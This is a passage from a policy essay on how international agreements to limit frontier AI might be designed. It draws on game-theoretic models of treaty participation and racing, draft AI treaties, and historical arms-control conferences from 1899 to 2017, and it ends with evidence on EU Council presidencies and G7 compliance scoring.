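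The clause works only if the other states would really abandon the agreement when one refuses to join. If nine states have ratified and the tenth refuses, the nine could drop the requirement and get 17 each, which is much better than nothing. The tenth knows this and may hold out. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) asked why states that could free-ride would bind themselves this way. In their model, states choose the minimum before they decide whether to join, and the minimum sustains a partial coalition. McEvoy and colleagues tested a similar game in experiments where players voted on the minimum. In some conditions, the rule was highly effective at producing cooperation. Players in such experiments don't have parliaments or rival companies, so the result is better evidence for the logic of the clause than for what governments would do.

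In the model, the coalition collapses when membership falls below the minimum. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, a treaty does not end merely because withdrawals leave it with fewer parties than it needed to enter into force, unless its text says otherwise. A state could therefore help bring a treaty into force and later withdraw, leaving the others bound. If drafters want the minimum to deter states from withdrawing as well as from refusing to join, they have to specify that the treaty ends when membership falls below it.

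The choice of minimum matters even more when states are unequal. An AI treaty that needed eight ratifications could enter into force without either of the two leading AI states. The drafters could name the states that must ratify, but each of those states would then have a veto. They could also set the minimum by economic output and population. Some advocates of a middle-power coalition would start it once its members had a fifth of the world's total of each. No single state would then have a veto, but the coalition could meet the minimum without a frontier AI developer in any member state.

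### Depth against breadth

A convener can also attract more states by making the text less demanding. A treaty's depth is how much it makes states do that they would not have done otherwise, and its breadth is how many states join. The two often seem to conflict. For example, if five states would accept limits up to a strictness of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 respectively, two would join a treaty with a common standard of 8, while all five would join one with a standard of 2.

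In Nordhaus's simulations, at medium tariff rates, a club with a target carbon price of $100 a ton produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than a club with a target of $50, because so many countries stayed out of the stricter club.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that compliance with treaties is often high because states write treaties that require little of them. They accepted other researchers' finding that states mostly comply with little enforcement, but rejected the conclusion that enforcement doesn't matter much. A treaty with full membership and perfect compliance may have changed nobody's behaviour. Similarly, if a summit declaration mostly describes what its signatories were already doing, the convener can report that they have all kept their word.

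Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replied that the conflict comes from assuming that all members must adopt the same level of policy. If they can adopt different levels, the trade-off disappears for a broad class of problems. In the five-state case, each state could promise the strictest limit it accepts, and the reluctant states would no longer hold back the keen ones. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, add that a single scale from shallow to deep is too simple because depth has several dimensions, such as how specific the obligations are.

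Gilligan's solution of letting states follow different rules works for some AI subjects and not others. States can have different rules on reporting accidents or testing models before release, and all of them may still gain. A ceiling on the largest training runs is harder to vary between states. If one leading state accepts a low ceiling and the other a high one, the dangerous models will come from the second, and the first is unlikely to stay in the agreement. A convener could reasonably seek an agreement among many states on reporting and a separate one among a few on limits.

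Breadth may also affect how long an agreement lasts. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds a trade-off between narrow, deep agreements that last and broad, shallow ones that don't. But in that model, a coalition whose members cooperate only partially can start small and become large, so a weak first text isn't always a mistake.

### Would the leaders agree to pause?

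In environmental models, restraint has a steady cost. Competition over AI may be more like a race, in which one state's restraint helps its rival win. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states deciding whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, which they define as AI that greatly outperforms people at virtually all economically relevant work.

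In the model, winning safely is worth 1. If the winner has been racing, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that reduces each state's payoff by *C*. There is no such risk if the winner has paused to concentrate on safety. Racing also improves a state's chance of winning. When two equally capable states both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance. If only one pauses, the other's chance rises to about 82 per cent under the model's setting for low technological uncertainty.

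A state whose rival has paused can also pause, for a safe 50 per cent chance of winning, or race, for a riskier 82 per cent chance. The model's formulas make these options equally good when *C*, the harm from catastrophe relative to the value of winning, is about 1.6. Below that, both states race. Above about 8.9, each prefers to pause even if the other races. In between, each state will do what it expects the other to do, so both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes.

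The same formulas show how the range moves when the assumptions change. All three cases concern states of equal capability.

| Assumptions | Both race if *C* is below | Each pauses whatever the other does if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

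A conference can help most in the middle range, the "world of trust," where governments would like to pause together but need some assurance about one another. Meetings and inspections can provide it. Below that range, reassurance does not help, and a convener could do more by persuading the leaders that the danger is greater than they think, or that the loser would still share in the benefits.

The result is different if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win four times out of five when both pause. With winner-takes-all stakes and low uncertainty, the leader would accept a mutual pause at almost any positive *C*. The state behind would accept it only if *C* were above about 3.1, because racing is its best hope of catching up.

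*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats the leader as the state that may need persuading. Given plausible values, even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning might join, and the laggard could offer concessions if the leader refused. The two analyses differ because Roussel and colleagues' model lets the leader keep its advantage during the pause, while this one assumes an agreement with very equal terms, under which the leader gives its advantage up. Negotiators would have to decide whether the leader keeps its advantage, and either choice would leave one of the two pivotal states with a complaint.

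Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic than most. They think the race is a trust dilemma, in which rational states prefer mutual restraint. They conclude that a treaty would be unlikely to need much enforcement. That follows if both governments see the danger the same way. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, and cite opinion polls, expert statements and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration is weak evidence, since most of its signatories had no frontier developer to restrain.

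Roussel and colleagues mention several limits of their model, including that its two states decide only once and have no internal politics. The researchers also expect that adding more capable states would make a pause harder to sustain. Countries that want to build their own frontier AI models would, if they succeeded, become extra competitors whose consent a pause would need.

### Draft treaties and their assumptions

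Treaty proposals for AI mostly assume that the leading states have already decided to cooperate. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), each party would ban such development within its borders. Only parties could own chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, or run certain AI infrastructure, which would be under international supervision. A state would therefore have to join the coalition to have a serious AI industry.

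States outside the agreement would face pressure to join, including sanctions and asset restrictions. As a last resort, MIRI's *Summary* also allows narrow cyber or military operations against facilities that are developing superintelligence. One objection is that such operations could start the war that the draft is meant to prevent. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the agreement at a conference and judged it technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but acknowledged that the political will does not yet exist.

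*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews gentler incentives. Members could share a joint research laboratory and the benefits of AI. A certification scheme could also require certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. According to the paper, other countries would have a strong incentive to join if the United States and China adopted such a scheme. As in the club example, this incentive arises after the largest members have joined and does little to bring them in.

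Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO members and China have signed a limit on the computing power used for training. If they can't switch off one another's data centres, they would comply mainly because cheating would damage their reputations. He recommends letting states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. Signatories would then have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. Easy exit should make states more willing to sign, but the agreement could collapse within four months.

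Almost all these schemes depend on knowing who is complying. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that international proposals rely on tools that do not yet meet the standard a treaty would need, such as meters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model. Governments might still agree to something cruder, such as inspections of large data centres, but cheats can gain more when a treaty restricts more.

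### Coalitions of middle powers

Other proposals start without the superpowers. The idea gained attention after the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, argued in a speech in Davos in January 2026 that democratic middle powers could work together to counter the breakdown of the world order. *A ‘Middle Power Coalition’ and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity* (Emerson, 2026) took up the idea and gave the European Union a major part. Neither proposal is specifically about AI, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that what counts as a middle power is still disputed.

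Some advocates want middle powers to push the leaders in AI into restraint. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht observes that the supply chain for computing power is long and vulnerable, so determined countries could use single links to slow AI down. Some plans go as far as export controls that tighten in stages until a superpower that refuses to slow down is economically isolated.

In the unequal-states example, this means the eight penalizing the leaders for refusing, which makes more sense than restraining themselves. But each member would bear the burden of its own pressure while all of them shared the gain, so each would again have a reason to free-ride. The superpowers can also respond to members one at a time. Washington could offer a country chips or threaten it with tariffs, and American rules already apply to some chipmaking equipment that other countries make with American technology.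 Advocates reply that members could share the losses from retaliation and punish defectors, but a new coalition is unlikely to be committed enough to do that.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative prefers that middle powers, which it calls "bridge powers", develop advanced AI together. Its paper *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Such a partnership would at least have something to offer its members. The main objection is cost. Brookings thinks no coalition of middle powers can match the superpowers' spending. It still favours a modest collective effort, and considers scattered national projects too small to matter.

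Forethought, a research group, recommends a different bargain. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, and suggests that countries such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands' European neighbours offer the United States the help it needs against China in exchange for protection of their own position. This gives the United States a reason to agree, but it would speed up the American side of the race, and a country tied to Washington may find it hard to convene talks that China trusts.

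### Six conditions to test

The models suggest six conditions under which a convener is more likely to get a coalition that acts. These conditions come from theory, so the historical record may show that some matter less than expected.

1. The convener can give something up or grant something. It might restrain its own developers, or offer chips or money. A convener that can do neither has to persuade a state that can.
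2. The pivotal states gain from the agreement, compared with what they would get by refusing. Gains for the other members don't make up for a loss here.
3. No single state can block the result. This conflicts with the previous condition when the agreement truly can't work without a particular state, but many conferences give a veto to states that it could do without.
4. Joining is safe before others join. A minimum-participation clause can ensure this if it counts the states that matter.
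5. Other states can observe whether a member complies, soon enough to respond before a cheat has gained a decisive lead.
6. No rival forum offers the same states more for less restraint.

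## What happened to states that called earlier arms-control conferences

Six arms-control conferences held between 1899 and 2017 can be used to test the six conditions, since their results are known. Russia called one and the United States led two. Middle powers led the other three, and the United States, Russia and China joined none of the resulting agreements.

### Russia at The Hague, 1899

In August 1898 Russia's foreign minister, Count Mikhail Muravyov, sent a circular proposing a conference to stop the growth of armaments. His second circular, which Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament* reproduces, described an "eager response of almost every Power". These polite replies were poor evidence of what governments would accept. According to Baker's *Hague Peace Conferences (1899 and 1907)* (2009), Tsar Nicholas II invited 59 states and 26 sent delegations, 20 of them European. Each state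 had one vote.

Russia was spending heavily on its forces, and some historians think the tsar mainly wanted to escape the cost of keeping up with Britain and Germany. Baker adds that he was genuinely interested in the work of Ivan Bloch, a banker who thought war was becoming less useful to states. Whatever his motive, he had little to offer. A freeze would have suited Russia, which was struggling to keep up, but its stronger rivals had no reason to accept one.

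The conference banned a few specific weapons, including expanding bullets and shells filled with poison gas, but did not limit the size of armies or navies. Instead, it unanimously resolved that restricting military spending was "extremely desirable". The resolution named no governments and none signed it, so none had to explain afterwards why spending kept rising.

The rest of the Russian programme did better. The Russian lawyer Friedrich Martens chaired the commission that wrote down the laws of land war. Another commission created the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which still exists, although states took only four cases to it before 1907. By 1901 every signatory except China and Turkey had ratified the conference's three main treaties. The Nuremberg tribunal later treated the 1907 version of the land-war rules as customary law.

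In July 1899, the Auckland Star's *The Peace Conference* carried a cable from Copenhagen reporting a rumour that the tsar was disappointed and Muravyov's position was shaky. Muravyov stayed in office until he died the following year. Russia did not become isolated. Its war with Japan delayed a second conference until 1907, but a larger and more varied group of states attended. Russia never got the relief from the arms race it had asked for.

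### The United States in Washington, 1921–22

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington Conference on 12 November 1921 by reviewing the record of the Hague conferences and concluding that the time for resolutions had passed. President Warren Harding had invited only Britain, France, Italy and Japan to negotiate naval limits, and four more states joined the talks on the Pacific. In *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Harding and Hughes (1921) defended the short list by arguing that these powers controlled most of the world's armament.

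Hughes, who also chaired the conference, then proposed which ships each of the three largest navies should destroy. The United States would scrap its older battleships and 15 unfinished capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), on which it had spent more than $330 million. That came to about 846,000 tons, compared with 583,000 for Britain and 449,000 for Japan. Nobody would build another capital ship for ten years.

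Refusing this offer would have been expensive. According to a U.S. Navy history, Woodrow Wilson, Harding's predecessor, had proposed more than 50 additional first-line ships, which would have taken the American fleet past Britain's. Britain was short of money after the war. In the take-it-or-leave-it model, the fallback was an arms race against the richest country in the world. But American voters had rejected Wilson's programme, so Hughes was partly giving up ships his country no longer wanted to pay for.

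Surprise also helped Hughes. His proposal caught the admirals unawares, and its instant popularity left them powerless (Goldstein and Maurer 1994, *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*). He wanted American, British and Japanese tonnage in the ratio 10:10:6, and according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, this opening figure became the standard for the rest of the talks. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's list, and Britain and the United States gained extra ships in exchange. They also promised Japan not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. But the final treaty kept Hughes's ratio, expressed as 5:5:3 (EBSCO, *Washington Disarmament Conference*). It took effect in 1923, once all five naval powers had ratified it.

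The United States gained more than any other convener in this group. It got equality with the British navy without having to build the ships to match it, and Britain gave up its alliance with Japan, which the United States disliked. The gains lasted about 15 years. The limits on battleships encouraged navies to develop aircraft carriers and submarines, and by the mid-1930s the treaty system no longer worked. Goldstein and Maurer also blame the system for slow British and American rearmament before the Second World War.

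### The Baruch Plan, 1946

After the Second World War the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, helped set up a 12-member UN commission on atomic energy, with Soviet agreement. On 14 June 1946 the US delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), which proposed an international authority that would manage or own every dangerous atomic activity, starting with raw materials, and would license and inspect the rest. Once this system was working and punishments were in place, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No state could veto the punishment of a violator.

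The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing to reverse the sequence, first banning the making and use of atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks. The American ambassador in Moscow described this position in a cable to Washington (Smith, 1946).

The order mattered because each side would have been exposed during the first stage of the other's plan. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up control of its uranium while the United States still had the bomb. If the deal had then collapsed, Washington would have kept its weapons and learned where the Soviet facilities were. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs, its only advantage, before anyone could check Soviet activity. Hughes had avoided this problem by having all three navies scrap ships at the same time.

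A better sequence might not have been enough to secure an agreement. Soviet documents discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin agreed in November 1946 to propose international inspection, partly because American criticism of the Soviet position was proving effective. But he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They find that the American administration had itself lost hope by mid-1946.

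On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing the American plan for international control of atomic energy, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council still had to act on the report, and the Soviet Union had a veto there, so the vote was not the "historic agreement" that the reporter Kihss (1946) called it. The plan was dead by early 1947, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and the United States went on building bombs. The United States kept its partners, and 11 states joined it in founding NATO in 1949. But it had lost the chance to prevent a Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one that August.

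### Canada and landmines, 1996–97

Canada's landmine conference grew out of frustration with the consensus rule of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons. In May 1996 the treaty's members finished revising its rules on landmines without banning them. Maslen and Herby, who took part in the later negotiations for the Red Cross, report in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) that more than 40 states already wanted a ban. Canada invited these states to Ottawa that October. Fifty countries took part, along with 24 observers, according to the Canadian Encyclopedia's *Anti-Personnel Mines around the World*.

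At the closing session, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the governments in the room by inviting every government to come back and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Canada then shared out the work, and had more control over the deadline than over the text. Austria wrote the drafts, Germany hosted a meeting on verification, Belgium held the main follow-up conference, and Norway hosted the final negotiation, which a South African chaired.

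The admission rule was probably as important as the deadline. Of the 156 states that attended the Brussels conference in June 1997, 97 signed a declaration supporting a comprehensive ban. Only states that supported this declaration could vote at the final negotiation in Oslo, so a government had to accept the aim before it could bargain over the wording. If consensus failed, two thirds of the voting states could adopt a text.

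The United States announced in August that it would take part in the Oslo talks. It wanted exceptions for Korea and for a type of anti-tank weapon packed with anti-personnel mines, a right to withdraw if attacked, and a long delay. Velin (1997) reported in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* that African states made up about a third of the participants, enough to deny these requests a two-thirds majority. The chairman looked for the majority view without holding a vote, and the Americans pulled out when they saw they would lose. Some delegates saw no point in weakening the text for Washington because they had calculated that this would still not attract Russia or China.

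*Landmine treaty leaves US out in cold* (Cornwell, 1997) described the United States as facing diplomatic isolation, not Canada, which had called the conference. In December 1997, 121 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa. It needed 40 ratifications to enter into force, and did so in March 1999.

Canada had no large arsenal to bargain with, but it had destroyed its own mines by the time the Mine Ban Treaty was signed. The treaty gave countries with minefields the right to seek help clearing them and required members able to help to do so.

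Canada's gains are harder to establish. Axworthy was nominated for the Nobel Peace Prize, according to the G7 Information Centre's *Non-Proliferation of Weapons (Land Mines)*. Canada won a seat on the UN Security Council in 1998, but it had won one in every decade since the 1940s, and its bids in 2010 and 2020 failed. The record shows some prestige and no sign of isolation.

### Two conferences on the Ottawa model

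Norway repeated the method with cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. In November 2006 the members of the same conventional weapons treaty failed to agree to negotiate a ban. Norway invited interested states to Oslo in February 2007, and 46 of the 49 that came endorsed a declaration promising a treaty by the end of 2008. Like Canada, Norway had a small stock of the weapons to give up and could help pay for clearance.

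The final negotiation, in Dublin in May 2008, also allowed a two-thirds vote, but 107 states adopted the text without needing one. As a concession to allies of the United States, the text lets their troops fight alongside forces that still use cluster munitions. Britain and Germany, which each had tens of millions of the small bombs, joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Ninety-four states signed in Oslo that December, and the convention took effect in 2010.

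A different group, which included Austria, Ireland, Mexico and South Africa, went further and sought a ban on nuclear weapons. They had no nuclear weapons to give up and nothing comparable to offer the states that had them. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted by 113 to 35 to call a conference, which met in New York under the Assembly's majority rules. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did every NATO member except the Netherlands. On 7 July 2017 the conference voted by 122 to 1, with the Netherlands against, to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France announced the same day that they did not intend ever to join it. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, after 50 ratifications.

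None of these conveners became visibly isolated. In 2020 Norway and Ireland, which had hosted the main cluster munitions meetings, won the two Security Council seats for which Canada had also run. All three had called or hosted such conferences, so convening cannot explain who won.

### How the six conditions fare

The table applies the conditions to each case. Some entries are matters of judgement, particularly those about what a state would have gained.

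| Condition | The Hague | Washington | Baruch Plan | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convener can give up or grant something | Little | Yes | Yes, but last | Some | Some | No |
| Pivotal states gain from the agreement | No | Yes | No | Depends on the aim | Depends on the aim | No |
| No single state can block the result | Yes, formally | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
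| Joining is safe before others join | Never arose | Yes | No | For most | For most | For unarmed states |
| Others can observe compliance in time | No | Mostly | Planned | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| No rival forum asks for less | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Whether the pivotal states stood to gain from an agreement best distinguishes the conferences that succeeded from those that failed. At Washington, each leading naval power preferred a deal to an arms race, and all of them accepted limits. At The Hague and in 1946, at least one leading power preferred to keep arming, and no procedure could change that.

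Which states were pivotal to the landmine treaty depends on its aim. If the aim was to clear fields in Angola and Mozambique, they were the affected countries and the donors, which gained from the treaty. Stopping the largest armies from using mines would have required states such as Russia and the United States, which did not join.

These cases give less support to the condition that no single state can block the result. Washington is the only one of the six conferences that limited the leading powers, and each of them could have blocked the treaty by refusing to ratify it. The three conferences with majority rules all produced treaties without the leading powers. Removing the veto made it easier to get a treaty, but it did not make the treaty more attractive to states that had wanted to use the veto.

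Rival forums mattered less than the theory predicted. Governments that disliked the landmine ban could point to the conventional weapons treaty, which had looser rules, and to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where, according to Arms Control Today, the consensus rule made another landmine accord unlikely any time soon. But few supporters of the ban left for these alternatives. In 2011 supporters of the cluster munitions ban even used the consensus rule to block a weaker agreement that the United States wanted.

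Verification also mattered less than expected for landmines, where the treaty relies mainly on members' own reports. One senior participant told Velin that this loose system set a bad precedent and told other states to "go away". Members accepted it because a neighbour's few hidden mines are not much of a threat, but a hidden AI training run could matter far more.

No middle power in these cases persuaded the United States, Russia or China to accept a limit. The only convener that persuaded the leading powers to accept limits was itself a leading power, and it offered to give up the most.

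### Did treaties without the great powers change anything?

Supporters of the landmine treaty think it changed the behaviour of states that never joined. Maslen and Herby argued in 1998 that laws of war rarely begin with universal support. Two major powers voted against the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, for example, yet the vast majority of states have observed it. The United States seemed to follow the same pattern with mines. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States used mines only once after the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002, produced no new ones, and gave more money for clearance than any other country.

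The timing weakens this argument. Landmine Monitor (2025) reports that the United States broke a 32-year moratorium on exporting mines when it sent them to Ukraine in 2024. The moratorium therefore began in 1992, before the treaty, so the treaty may have helped to sustain it but cannot have started it. The campaign against mines was already under way and may have produced both. American restraint weakened further in December 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that lets commanders decide where to use types of mine that the treaty bans.

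Such treaties have bound some states with a lot to give up, although sceptics say they bind only states with little to give up. Britain and Germany gave up large stocks of cluster munitions. Finland and Poland, which both joined the landmine treaty in 2012, each destroyed about a million mines, Poland mostly before it joined. But both have now left the treaty, together with the three Baltic states.

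According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025), Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the landmine ban, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. All five cited regional security. Each withdrawal took effect six months after notice, so the Baltic states were out on 27 December, and the mine-clearance charity MAG gave 10 January and 20 February 2026 as the dates for Finland and Poland. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again.

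Ukraine could not leave the landmine ban treaty, which does not let a country withdraw while it is at war. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members rejected this. Landmine Monitor found that Ukraine had been using mines, though Russia, which never joined, uses them far more widely. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, and Poland's prime minister said that month that his country might follow, as Arms Control Today's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* reported.

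The departures look smaller as a share of the membership. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that 162 countries are still bound by the treaty, with Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga among the newest. An analysis on ReliefWeb suggests that states withdrew more to show resolve than to gain a useful weapon. ABC also reports 6,929 casualties from mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, most of them civilians. Old explosives caused some of these casualties, so the total is a poor measure of whether the treaty restrains anyone today.

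Most plausibly, these treaties restrain states, including some with large stockpiles to destroy, when restraint requires little sacrifice, but stop working when a threatened government thinks it needs the weapon. They can also discourage states that haven't joined but have other reasons to hold back. The nuclear ban has had less room to influence the armed states because they consider the weapon essential. In 2020 the United States pressed countries that had ratified the treaty to withdraw, which suggests the treaty bothered it, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

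This is a discouraging precedent for a frontier AI treaty without the United States or China. Such a treaty would have to restrain the leading developers' governments when they thought a more capable model mattered most. The same doubt applies to negotiations on autonomous weapons, where some campaigners want to copy the Ottawa process.

### Why the comparison is limited

Six cases cannot show which condition causes success, especially when several conditions tend to occur together. These six are also famous, which makes them a poor sample. For example, the 1921 conference alone would lead readers to overestimate what an American invitation could do. The United States had already secured the Washington treaty when it called another naval conference, in Geneva, in 1927. France and Italy refused to take part in the negotiations, and the three remaining powers failed to agree on cruisers.

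The cases are also not independent. Hughes designed his offer with The Hague's failure in mind, Norway copied Canada, and sceptics of the Baruch Plan cited the naval treaties as proof that agreements need strict enforcement. Even the lesson drawn from a single conference can change. In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's book, the historian Ernest May describes how commentators in the 1920s praised the Washington conference as bold, while those of the 1930s treated it as wishful thinking.

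Because a single shock could have changed the outcome of the 1946 negotiations, Zaidi and Dafoe draw lessons less from that outcome than from how officials formed beliefs and made decisions. They also list differences between early nuclear technology and AI. Governments controlled atomic research, whereas private companies lead in AI and have already spread it through the economy. Negotiators in 1946 had seen atomic bombs destroy two cities. Enlarging a nuclear arsenal adds little once a state can retaliate after any attack, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful.

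Private ownership of AI models limits what a convening government can offer. Hughes could offer to scrap unfinished battleships because his government owned them. An American president who wanted to offer to delete a frontier model would need the company's agreement or a legal power to compel it. Mines and cluster bombs did not raise this problem because armies held the stocks and could destroy them on orders.

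Hughes proposed limits on battleships, cruisers, submarines and aircraft carriers, but not on naval aircraft, because navies could easily adapt certain commercial planes. Frontier models pose the same problem, since one model can serve a hospital and an army. The data centres that train the largest models are easier to count than aircraft were, so a treaty might limit those instead, but their owners would still face civilian demand for more.

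## What statistics say about hosts, summit promises and treaties

Six famous conferences are too few to show how much a convener usually gains. Statistical studies cover far more decisions, though mostly outside AI. Researchers have tested whether the chair of a negotiation does better than the other negotiators, whether governments keep the promises they make at summits, and whether treaties change what states do.

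### Why conveners may have done well anyway

States are more likely to call a conference when they expect others to come, so a convener that ends up with many partners might have had them anyway. This is a selection problem, because conveners differ from other states even before the conference.

Suppose 20 states are thinking of calling a conference. Ten are popular, and 30 governments usually support their proposals. The other ten usually get 10 supporters. Eight of the popular states and two of the unpopular ones hold conferences, which have no effect on their support. The ten conveners will still average 26 supporters, against 14 for the others. Anyone who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that convening a conference adds 12 supporters.

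Comparing each state with its own past would give the right answer here, because nobody's support changed. It would overstate the benefit of calling a conference if states tend to call them when their standing is already rising. It could also understate the benefit, since a state that calls a conference out of weakness may seem to have lost influence because of it. Russia, for example, called the 1899 conference while it was struggling to keep up in an arms race.

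Researchers could separate the effect of hosting from a state's existing popularity if hosts were chosen at random. They can assign the chair at random in a mock negotiation, but governments don't decide by lottery whether to call a summit. The nearest substitute in real diplomacy is a chair that rotates in a fixed order, because a state's turn then doesn't depend on its popularity.

### What the chair gains in the European Union

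National ministers negotiate laws in the Council of the European Union, whose presidency passes to a new government every six months. In *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, Häge (2019) distinguishes the presidency's control over how much time each subject gets from its influence over the content of compromises.

The evidence that presidencies affect how much time the Council spends on a subject is more consistent. In an earlier study, Häge examined meetings of the Council's working parties from 1995 to 2014. In most policy areas, changes of presidency accounted for 10 to 35 per cent of the variation over time in a subject's share of the meetings. He had no direct measure of what each presidency wanted, so some of that variation may come from events that fell in the same six months. Case studies show more directly how presidencies use their control over timing. In 1999 Germany,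 which then held the presidency, postponed a law on scrapped cars that governments had already informally agreed, and used the delay to gather enough opponents to block it.

Influence over content is harder to measure, because it requires estimating what the governments would have agreed under a different chair. Most studies use a data set on 66 proposed laws from around 1999 and 2000. Experts placed each government's position on a scale from 0 to 100 and estimated how much it cared. *The council presidency in the European Union* (Thomson, 2008) found that outcomes were closer to the position of the state that held the chair when a law was adopted, but the result was significant only at the 10 per cent level. *The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making* (Schalk, Torenvlied and colleagues, 2007) also found that the presidency helped only in the final stages.

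Warntjen (2008), in *The Council Presidency*, objected that distances on these scales mean different things for different issues. In one education programme, the distance from 0 to 100 on one issue was the difference between no money and €2.5 billion. On another, it was the difference between two ways of describing European education. He therefore tested only whether each outcome was closer to a state's position than a bargaining model predicted. He used two models because there is no agreed account of how the Council bargains.

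The compromise model assumes that governments meet in the middle. It predicts the average of their positions, weighted by voting power and by how much each government cares:

outcome = Σ(*s* × *v* × *p*) ÷ Σ(*s* × *v*)

Here *p* is a government's position, *v* its voting power and *s* the importance it attaches to the issue. Suppose three governments with equal votes want 20, 50 and 80. If they care equally, the prediction is 50. If the third cares twice as much as the others, the prediction rises to 57.5.

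The pivot model assumes hard bargaining. Suppose seven governments have one vote each, a law needs five votes, and all seven want to move policy in the same direction. The law then matches the position of the government third closest to the status quo, because the four that want more change cannot pass anything without its vote.

Warntjen analysed 1,381 observations, each one state's position on one of 94 issues. For a state without the support of the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, holding the presidency at final adoption raised the chance of doing better than the pivot model predicted from 14.5 to 30.8 per cent, and the chance of doing better than the compromise model predicted from 28.2 to 43.7 per cent. The Commission's support raised these chances slightly more, by 18 and 22 percentage points respectively. Holding the presidency earlier, when the Commission introduced a proposal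 or when governments first reached political agreement, made no consistent difference.

These estimates have two weaknesses. Each issue closed under only one presidency, so they rest on fewer than a hundred cases of chairing. More seriously, although the presidency rotates on a fixed schedule, the state holding it has a large say in which laws are finished. A presidency that dislikes where a law is heading can leave it to its successor, as Britain did in 1992 with a directive on working time. The selection problem then returns, because the laws that pass under a presidency tend to be ones it already liked. Warntjen accepts that the presidency may influence the timing of decisions more than their content.

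This may explain a disagreement that Häge describes. Most case studies find that presidencies have limited influence over content, while the quantitative studies all find some influence. But many of the quantitative studies share one data set, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Studies of money are better evidence, because a government can't easily postpone a budget until another state holds the presidency. Aksoy found that states holding the presidency during budget negotiations received a larger share of EU transfers, and Carnegie and Marinov found that presidencies steered more development aid to their former colonies. Häge finds these results puzzling, since a simple majority of the other governments could have overruled the presidency.

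The chair probably gains some advantage, mostly at the end of the talks. A state that convenes an AI conference and writes the first draft may give up much of that advantage if it lets someone else run the closing session. The advantage is also likely to be smaller than in the EU, because a pivotal state can refuse to sign.

### How Toronto scores summit promises

Influence over a text matters little if governments then ignore it. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has checked since 1996 whether G7 members keep their summit promises. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) sets out the method. Researchers divide the leaders' documents into separate commitments, then pick the ones they consider priorities and follow each member's actions until the next summit.

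A member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for work in progress or for an obstacle outside the government's control, and −1 for failure. To turn an average into a percentage, the researchers add 1, divide by 2 and multiply by 100, so an average of +0.67 becomes 83.5 per cent.

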